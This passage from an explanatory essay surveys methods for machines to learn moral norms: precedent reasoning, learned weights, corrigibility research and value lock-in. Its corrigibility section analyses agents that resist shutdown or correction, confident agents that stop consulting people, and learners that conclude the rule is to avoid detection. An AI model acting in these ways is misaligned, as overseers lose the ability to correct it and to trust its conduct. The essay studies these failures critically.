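In this method, people supply the list of reasons and how they affect one another, and a *genetic algorithm* estimates the weights. It keeps ten candidate sets of weights and counts how many known verdicts each set reproduces. It then combines some of the sets, changes a few weights at random, and repeats the process up to 100 times. With 50 reasons and 200 training cases, the estimated weights gave the right verdict in about 90% of new cases.

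In tests that used only artificial cases, accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers replaced the verdicts in about 40% of the training cases with random ones. But giving every consideration the same weight produced the right verdict 62–73% of the time, so much of the success came from the structure rather than the learned weights.

A method that tolerates so many wrong verdicts also responds weakly to a single right one. Karim's objection would be one case among 200, and the algorithm could settle on weights that contradict it if they fit the others well enough. Constraint demotion would act on the objection at once, which is better if the objection is sound but worse if it is mistaken.

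### Treating decisions as precedents

Common-law courts correct and extend the law one case at a time. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) proposes that machines could acquire norms in the same way, and discusses a robot childminder as an application. The approach builds on the *reason model*, a formal account of precedent that the philosopher John Horty developed with Trevor Bench-Capon.

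In this model, a decision records the facts, the outcome and the reason for it. The decision shows that this reason outranks any reason, or combination of reasons, that favoured the other side in that case. Later decisions may add priorities but must not contradict the existing ones.

The four choices in the worked example can serve as precedents. They put No-harm above Keep-promises and above No-deceit, and No-deceit above Keep-promises and above Obey. Horty's model assumes that each reason always favours the same side, as in a lawsuit, so it does not quite fit constraints that win some conflicts and lose others. The next table shows which new decisions these precedents allow.

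| New decision | Priority it would add | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to Karim to keep the promise to Rosa | Keep-promises over No-deceit | No |
| Break a promise because a manager orders it | Obey over Keep-promises | Yes |
| Keep a promise although a manager orders otherwise | Keep-promises over Obey | Yes |
| Lie because a promise and an order both require it | Keep-promises and Obey together over No-deceit | Yes |
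| Injure someone because a manager orders it | Obey over No-harm | Yes |

The shop assistant's decision about the secret defect rules out the lie to Karim. No precedent covers a conflict between a promise and an order, so the first person to face one can decide either way. That decision then binds the agent in later cases. Constraint demotion couldn't settle this conflict either.

The precedents also permit a lie that a strict ranking would forbid. In a strict ranking, if No-deceit outranks each of two constraints separately, it also outranks them together. The reason model doesn't assume this, because nobody has yet decided a case in which a promise and an order both favoured lying. It therefore allows several lesser reasons to outweigh a greater one.

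Alarmingly, the precedents allow the agent to injure someone on a manager's orders. No-harm outranks No-deceit and No-deceit outranks Obey, so anyone reading the cases would conclude that No-harm outranks Obey. But the model's definition collects the priorities from separate cases without chaining them. An agent that used precedents this way would need either a rule for chaining priorities or a precedent for every pair of constraints that matters.

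Contradictory precedents disrupt this method less than contradictory choices disrupt constraint demotion. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto studies a version of the rule, suggested by Horty, that allows a new decision only if it adds no new contradiction to the record. Suppose the record also includes the second employee, who obeyed an order to deceive a client. The record now ranks honesty above obedience and obedience above honesty, so the agent may decide conflicts between them either way. It still may not lie to Karim, because that would create a new contradiction between honesty and promises. Under constraint demotion, the second employee's choice also temporarily disrupted the learner's ranking of promises.

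Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible, however much the precedents conflict. The number of comparisons needed to check a decision grows in proportion to the number of precedents, whereas the number needed to check every combination of reasons directly would grow exponentially with the number of reasons.

Someone still has to identify the reasons present in each case, and misreading the situation would cause errors at this step. WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems* describes a project, co-led by Horty, that aims to combine language models with logic and legal reasoning to acquire norms.

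### Why an agent would accept correction

All these methods assume that the agent lets people correct it. An agent that maximises a fixed reward function has a reason to resist correction, because it will usually collect less of that reward if people change its goals or switch it off.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes value learning as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. A robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning should therefore learn to make coffee for that person, not to want it for itself. The robot also has a reason to ask questions, and the person has a reason to teach. For example, someone in the office might object to a small lie they would normally let pass, because the objection would teach the assistant something useful.

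In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea to analyse when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action if its value to them, U, is positive, and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot doesn't know U, so it averages over the values it thinks possible, which E denotes here:

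- acting immediately is worth E[U];
- switching itself off is worth 0;
- waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative, because the person will stop only the harmful actions.

Suppose the office assistant can ask people before lying to Karim. The lie is worth 10 if they want it and −10 if they don't, and saying nothing is worth 0. The table gives the expected value of lying immediately and of asking first.

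| Assistant's confidence that people want the lie | Lie immediately | Ask people who are always right | Ask people who are wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

As the assistant becomes more confident, it gains less from asking. At 99% confidence, asking people who never err is worth only 0.1 more than lying immediately, so a slight delay would make it stop asking. If people are right 80% of the time, the assistant does better by ignoring them once its confidence exceeds 80%.

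That would be reasonable if its confidence were justified. But an assistant with no constraint against deceit could not count the lie as bad, so it would have no reason to ask. An assistant that underestimated people's judgment would also stop listening to them too soon. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that errors in how programmers specify the possible reward functions can remove an agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The incentive is therefore least reliable in badly built agents, which are the ones people most need to correct.

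Uncertainty still helps in ordinary cases if the agent tracks it. A learner that keeps every ranking that fits the evidence, instead of a single set of layers, will detect that the evidence doesn't settle whether promises or orders come first, and can ask.

Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance as long as one small, verified component works. The moral advisor in the design by Jahn and colleagues similarly has the final say over the rest of the system. An agent designed this way will also defer to people when they are wrong.

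### Whose objections count

Rosa would probably approve of the lie that Karim objects to. If the assistant accepts corrections from whichever user it is talking to, it will learn from Rosa to keep secrets and from Karim to reveal them. Both have a stake in the answer, but neither speaks for the office. Dargasz suggests that a group of the system's stakeholders could act as judge. Jahn and colleagues leave open who should judge.

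Anderson and Anderson want a consensus of ethicists, and hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Their ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. A machine can leave that decision to a person, but the assistant can't always leave Karim's question to somebody else, because even refusing to answer may give Rosa away if it normally answers such questions.

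When judges contradict each other, the outcome depends on the method. Dargasz's update rule only adds priorities, so if one judge puts promises first and another puts honesty first, each is ranked above the other. Anderson and Anderson's program prompts the ethicist for a feature that distinguishes the cases. This is useful if the judges noticed different things, but if one of them simply made a mistake, the ethicist could add a distinction that doesn't exist. In a system of precedents, an early mistake remains and later decisions must be consistent with it. With the genetic algorithm, correct judgments outweigh occasional errors, but the errors in its test were random. If most judges in an office share a blind spot, such as excusing lies to junior staff, the algorithm will learn it too.

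People also correct only what they notice. Karim found out about the lie because Rosa got the job and left. Otherwise he might never have known, and the assistant might have taken his silence for approval. The system that Jahn and colleagues describe treats a lack of feedback as meaning that no violation occurred. If colleagues object only to the lies they discover, a flexible learner could conclude that the rule is to avoid detection. Judges who check a random sample of its conversations would reduce this risk, though in this case they would also learn Rosa's secret.

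It may help to separate the power to stop an agent from the power to change its priorities. Stopping the assistant for an afternoon does little harm and is easy to reverse, so Karim could have that power whether or not he is right. Changing the ranking affects everyone, so it should take more than his objection. The assistant could record who made each objection and ask a wider group what it should have told Karim. If nine in ten say that it should have kept the promise whatever the consequences, it has learned that Karim disagrees with most of the group, and it has no reason to change its account of the office's ranking. Karim could accept that account and still think the office's priorities are wrong.

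## Whether the learner is bound to the values of the society it observes

If Karim thinks the office's priorities are wrong, he can try to change his colleagues' minds. An assistant that learned those priorities by watching the same colleagues may have no other values by which to judge the priorities. This hardly matters in a dispute about a job application, but it matters a great deal in a society that does something terrible.

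In a hypothetical society that allows slavery, most free citizens who find an escaped enslaved person return that person to the owner. The constraint Property forbids keeping from people what they legally own, and Liberty forbids holding people against their will or helping others to do so. A citizen who returns someone violates Liberty to avoid violating Property, so constraint demotion moves Liberty below Property. An agent that acts on this ranking will help catch people who escape.

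The argument that such an agent cannot do any better has four steps:

1. All its evidence about moral priorities comes from the society's choices.
2. Its learning method prefers the ranking that fits those choices best.
3. A successful learner therefore ends up with the society's ranking.
4. The agent acts on that ranking and has no other standard.

The first step is true of an agent that watches only one society, but not of a language model, which may have read abolitionist pamphlets along with defences of slavery. The step also relies on an unstated decision about whose choices count. Enslaved people are members of the society too, and some of them risk death to leave. If the designers include their choices, the ranking that fits best may well put Liberty first, so designers who leave those choices out have decided the outcome before the agent sees any data.

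The second step is roughly true of every method that learns from choices, but a ranking that fits the choices well is only a good description of them. The third step also provides only a description, and only if people face the conflicts that would reveal the ranking. The fourth step is a design decision. An anthropologist could infer the same ranking from the same choices and still help people escape that society.

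Saying that the learner is "bound" to local values could mean any of three things, which should be assessed separately: that it can't represent any other ranking of values, that it won't adopt another, or that it has no grounds for criticising the one it learned.

### Representing other rankings

If all societies share the same constraints, an agent that has learned one ranking can represent all the others. With four constraints, half of the possible rankings put Liberty above Property, and the agent can work out which decisions follow from any of these without seeing a society that uses it. A learner that uses weights can do the same by changing the weights.

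This works only if the agent has the right constraints and applies them to the right people. Suppose the free citizens don't regard enslaved people as full persons, and the agent learns from them what Liberty covers. Returning an enslaved person to an owner then violates no constraint, while sheltering them violates Property. Reordering the constraints can't correct this, just as it couldn't for the office assistant that saw no rule against its lie. The agent would have to change its view of whom Liberty protects.

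### Adopting the local ranking

An agent that only imitates will adopt the moral priorities of the society it observes, and some researchers consider that the right aim. Oliveira and colleagues argue for cultural attunement because no universal moral code has won agreement. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, worry about the consequences but grant that trying to reflect prevailing norms has some democratic legitimacy. They also point out that widely accepted principles leave many decisions open. No shared account of human rights determines whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, or how to divide scarce medicine between people with different diseases.

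For many customs, the learner should clearly follow local practice. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, give the example of joining a busy road. In some countries drivers pull out without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same move could cause a crash, so a self-driving car that learned to drive in one country could be dangerous in another.

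Local expectations matter in driving because they affect what is safe, but they don't change what happens to an enslaved person whom a citizen returns to an owner. The lack of a universal moral code is also a weaker argument for imitating a society's values than it seems, because the slave-holding society has no agreed code either. If disagreement between societies is a reason not to impose one society's moral priorities on another, then disagreement between owners and the people they enslave is a reason not to impose the owners' priorities.

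As with the rulebooks for self-driving cars, designers could fix a few constraints at the top of the agent's priorities, such as a ban on helping to confine innocent people, and leave the rest to local choices. They would then need a justification for the ban that doesn't depend on what the society does.

### Getting an "ought" from what people do

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson hold that observation can never justify a moral claim. The fact that people behave in racist ways doesn't imply that they ought to. Asking for people's judgments doesn't help, because "many people find deception to be unethical" is still a fact about people, whereas "lying is unethical" is a moral claim. Adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" would allow a moral claim to be derived from such facts, but more facts about what people value can't justify that premise.

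Better data wouldn't solve the problem either. People can act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for example by favouring members of their own group. Psychologists call this *bounded ethicality*. Learning from professional ethicists wouldn't avoid it, because their judgments are open to similar biases. Developers therefore need independent principles even to decide which data are fit to learn from.

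This objection counts against imitation as much as against criticism. An agent that returns an escaped person because most citizens would do so assumes that it ought to do what most citizens do, and it didn't learn that by watching them. Whatever the agent does, somebody has given it at least one moral assumption, and the dispute is about which assumption that should be.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose a hybrid in which principles do all the moral work and observation only checks facts. An agent states its plan as "if these reasons apply, do this". Each principle then produces a *test proposition*, which has to be true for the plan to be ethical. According to the *generalization principle*, for instance, a person with reasons C for doing A must be able to believe that the following is possible:

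everyone to whom C applies does A, and C still applies to me, and I do A

| Plan | Principle | What observation has to establish | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a watch because you want it and can get away with it | Generalization | Whether theft would stay easy if everyone did this | Wrong, because shops would add security |
| Use an ambulance's siren on every trip to save time | Generalization | Whether drivers would still make way | Wrong if they would start to ignore sirens |
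| Join a main road without waiting for a gap | Greatest total benefit | What local drivers expect | Depends on the place |
| Enslave someone | Respect for autonomy | Whether this blocks that person's own plans | Wrong |

The autonomy principle forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. The argument for it is that if my reasons justify overriding your plans, they also justify anyone with the same reasons in overriding mine. On this argument, I would be deciding not to do what I have decided to do. Pulling a pedestrian out of the way of a car they haven't seen doesn't violate the principle, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if no car was coming.

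With these principles, an agent in the slave-holding society would only need to observe that people try to leave and that owners stop them. The citizens' approval would not matter. The office assistant could also test its lie to Karim. Its reasons for lying were that he asked about a secret and would believe a denial. If every assistant lied for those reasons, nobody would believe denials, so the lie fails the test. Declining to discuss colleagues' plans passes because it would still protect secrets if every assistant did it.

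Kim, Hooker and Donaldson explain why they find their principles reasonable but don't try to defend them in full, and one of their examples raises doubts. A pedestrian runs in front of a car that another car is following closely, so braking may cause a crash. They conclude that the driver must brake, because the driver can believe that a crash might not happen, "even if this is improbable", whereas failing to brake will certainly injure the pedestrian. Most people would also brake, but the same reasoning seems to require braking even when braking is 99% likely to kill five people in a bus behind.

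Anyone who rejects that verdict will want to revise the principle because of a judgment about a particular case, and observers can collect such judgments. So although principles can't be derived from conduct, people do use their reactions to cases to correct principles, as well as the reverse. Parker and Parker's ranking, which came from scripture, is just as independent of local conduct, but it gives people who don't accept scripture no reason to follow it.

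### Criticism from within the society

A society's record may contain grounds for criticising it. Suppose kidnappers seize a free man and sell him to a buyer who doesn't know his history. The neighbours free him, although the buyer paid for him. They violate Property to protect Liberty, but do the reverse when an enslaved person escapes, so no ranking of the two constraints fits both choices.

A good learner would look for a relevant difference between the two cases, and the citizens would answer that the man was born free. The agent could make their choices consistent by adding that condition to Liberty. It could also check whether the citizens care about birth in any other context. If the condition does nothing except permit slavery, the agent has some reason to suspect that the citizens invented it for that purpose.

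Even a clear inconsistency doesn't show which choice should change, because the citizens could also become consistent by leaving the kidnapped man with his buyer. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, personal attachments led agents to resolve such conflicts by widening their concern, but hatred led them to narrow it.

Minorities are another source of criticism of a society's values. Suppose a few citizens hide people who escape, despite severe legal penalties. A learner that looks for the ranking with the fewest contradictions will treat their choices as errors. Yet the risk they take is good evidence of conviction, whereas a citizen who returns someone may only be afraid of the law. Kenward and Sinclair describe moral progress as the work of people who persuade the majority to adopt an initially minority view.

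But another minority may want to extend slavery to debtors, and may be just as brave, so the agent can't recognise reformers by their numbers or courage. Kenward and Sinclair offer a partial test: a change in values is progress if it makes large-scale catastrophic suffering much less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Abolition passes this test, but enslaving debtors doesn't. The test is deliberately minimal, but it still relies on values that the majority in this society may not share.

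A society may also profess rules that its members don't follow. If its constitution says that all people are born free, an agent can compare the professed ranking of values with the practised one and report the difference. Kenward and Sinclair note that professed values tend to be more progressive than conduct because it is easier to profess a value than to act on it. They mention software for screening job applicants that learned to discriminate against women from the decisions of employers who professed to oppose sexism.

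Criticising a society by the values it professes has the advantage that its citizens already accept the premise, but it doesn't always favour the better side. Huckleberry Finn believed that helping Jim escape from slavery was wrong, and helped him anyway. A learner that trusted what Huck professed over what he did would have sent Jim back.

### Principles that people with different morals could accept

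An agent's designers could look for principles that people with different values would all regard as fair, instead of deciding which values are correct. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites, takes this view. People may accept the same principle for different reasons. One person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because rights have helped restrain governments.

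Requiring actual agreement wouldn't help in the slave-holding society, because the owners would refuse to free the people they enslave. The political philosopher John Rawls suggested asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Few people would accept slavery if they might turn out to be enslaved. An agent could apply this test using its observations, since the risks that enslaved people take to escape show how bad their lives are. But someone has to decide who takes part in the imagined choice. If only those the owners regard as people are included, the test will permit slavery.

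*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends aligning each system with norms that suit its role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. Preferences then serve as evidence about those norms rather than as the target. The paper argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

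An assistant built this way would need to know what a good assistant does, but it wouldn't need a complete theory of ethics. According to the paper, a good assistant respects the user's values, admits uncertainty about them, and doesn't help the user harm others. An assistant in a slave owner's household might plan meals and keep accounts but refuse to help find someone who had escaped.

The paper also notes that preferences can mislead. People who live under oppression may adapt their wishes to what they can get, so an enslaved person who asks only for a better meal may want much more. Most raters may also overlook the same problem, such as a form of discrimination. The paper therefore suggests giving more weight to the people a harm affects most and, when disagreement is serious, perhaps giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. This rule would immediately reverse the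 learned ranking in the slave-holding society, but in Karim's office it might give Rosa a veto over everyone else, so it needs limits.

People may not agree on norms. The paper replies that a system can follow norms that people *would* agree on, as in the virtual bargaining that may explain exceptions to everyday rules. It adds that each group can have its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. Neither reply deals with a group powerful enough to ignore everyone else. The paper accepts that bargaining is fair only under certain conditions, such as a fair starting position. An agent can't learn these conditions from a society that lacks them, and the paper accepts that creating them is political as well as technical work.

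### Extrapolating from reflection

People often want something only because they are mistaken. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B.

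Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a very powerful AI system should work out and act on humanity's collective volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The last two conditions go beyond correcting errors of fact. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would exclude the killing from Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

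Yudkowsky uses three measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is how far a person's wishes contradict each other.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The system would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would weigh how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the result of the extrapolation was too chaotic, the system would consult a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

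Several of these features would help a learner in the slave-holding society. Owners who think enslaved people are content have a false belief, which extrapolation would correct. Owners who say that all people are born free have muddled wishes, while enslaved people's wish to escape is strong and clear. Yudkowsky's proposal also includes all of humanity, so the owners would be only a small part of the evidence.

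But a slave owner may know exactly what slavery does and still want it, without contradiction. More knowledge and faster thinking might only make them a more efficient owner. We can only guess whether growing up further with others would change that. The proposal also lacks a method. Yudkowsky describes the step from a person's mind to their volition as "something complicated" and calls the three measures ad hoc. He warns that people who help a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are unreliable at it and too fond of interfering. An artificial agent would have to prove much better at this before anyone let it overrule a whole society's stated wishes.

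### Extrapolating from history

History offers evidence of how moral views have changed, so a learner could study the changes as well as the views. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, assembled 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train a smaller and a larger language model for each of nine centuries. These 18 models stand in for people of their time. The researchers measured each model's values on 19 dimensions with several thousand questions, and set three tasks:

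- **Follow:** keep up with each century's values as they change.
- **Predict:** come close to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** interact with the model of a century and influence its values, while history also moves them on.

One of the two approaches tested retrains the agent on the values of each new century. The other extrapolates by adjusting the preference data to continue the trend and training the agent on the result. A first-order version continues the latest change, and a second-order version also accounts for how that change is itself changing. The table gives results for one training method, direct preference optimization. Higher scores are better.

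| Approach | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current values | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 30.1 | 39.0 |

The agent that did not try to predict future values matched them most closely. Second-order extrapolation did best when the agent could influence the values around it, but its lead was small, since retraining on current values with a different training method scored 38.6 on the same task. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They also report that the historical models reflect their centuries' values only to a limited extent, and that the texts have little cultural diversity. More than 99% of the documents are in English.

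Better data would not solve a deeper problem, which is that an agent scores well by resembling later centuries, whatever those centuries were like. This is because the researchers, to avoid building in their own views, made no assumption about which direction counts as progress. European countries took a much larger part in the slave trade in the two centuries after 1500. An agent that predicted well in 1500 would have predicted this increase, and one that acted on its predictions would have contributed to it. Trends also reverse. In the same collection of texts, religion peaked in the 16th century and dropped sharply after the 17th.

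A learner can still use history as a source of reasons. Societies have abandoned rankings of moral priorities that they later regarded as terrible mistakes, and the historical record includes arguments that persuaded them. The learner could look for similar arguments about present practices, but it would still have to judge whether they were good.

### When learned values feed back into society

An agent that gives advice changes the choices it learns from. Suppose 60% of citizens would return a person who had escaped slavery and 40% would shelter them. An assistant learns the majority's ranking and advises everyone to return people, and a quarter of those who would have sheltered someone follow the advice. The share who return people rises to 70%. If the assistant learns from the new choices and this happens twice more, the share reaches 83%. The assistant then has much stronger evidence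 for the ranking, although nobody has learned anything new about slavery.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this kind of loop mathematically. One AI system and a number of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own noisy measurements and consult the system, which forms its view from theirs. The people treat the system's view as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. Let N be the total number of participants including the AI system, λ₁ how much the system trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the system, where 1 means as much as themselves. If

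(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group is certain not to settle on the truth, however many measurements people make. Below that threshold, it is certain to reach it. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough to cross the threshold. The condition is less easily met in very large groups than the formula suggests, because people tend to give each member of a large crowd less weight.

The model concerns a quantity with a correct value, and people disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. Double counting can happen either way, because a group can become more and more certain of a ranking by hearing its own opinion repeated.

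The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all played by a small language model, held opinions on four questions, including whether population decline is good for young people. In each round they consulted an authority that had only summarised their own views. On all four questions, the group converged near one extreme instead of in the middle. Some convergence was almost inevitable, since the agents had instructions on how far to trust the authority and received no new facts. The drift to the extremes is more surprising, but it may reflect the tendencies of that language model.

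The evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. If a feedback loop exists, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages should fall, and should fall faster after each new version, because developers train new versions on more recent human data. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend in variety turned downward at all three version changes available for study. Among the most active users, the estimated effect of new versions was a loss of variety in all six analyses, but it was statistically significant in only two.

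Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. The measure is also indirect, since someone who raises fewer moral topics with a chatbot may be using it for other work without having changed their mind. The study gives reason to watch for a feedback loop, but doesn't establish that chatbots have narrowed people's values.

Kenward and Sinclair expect machines to slow moral change for a different reason. People may hand over moral decisions to machines, and someone who has delegated a decision is harder for a reformer to persuade. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to law, where old rules can survive long after the conditions that produced them. English employment law, for example, still contains rules that judges developed for masters and servants. Advice based on ordinary conduct may also give people an excuse for falling short of the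 values they profess.

Kenward and Sinclair do not think giving machines more progressive values is a simple remedy. Engineers would have to choose those values, and nobody has authorised them to. People also tend to resent those who seem to claim the moral high ground, and may resent a machine even more. Kenward and Sinclair knew of no research that tested this reaction to moral advice from machines, so their prediction rests on studies of how people treat one another.

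An agent could reduce the risk of feedback by recording whom it has advised and giving less weight to their later choices. It could also describe the disagreement instead of passing on the majority's ranking as advice. A citizen who asked what to do about an escaped person would then learn that six in ten citizens return people and four in ten don't, and what each side says. If the citizen asked the agent to send for the owner, the agent would still have to decide whether to do it.
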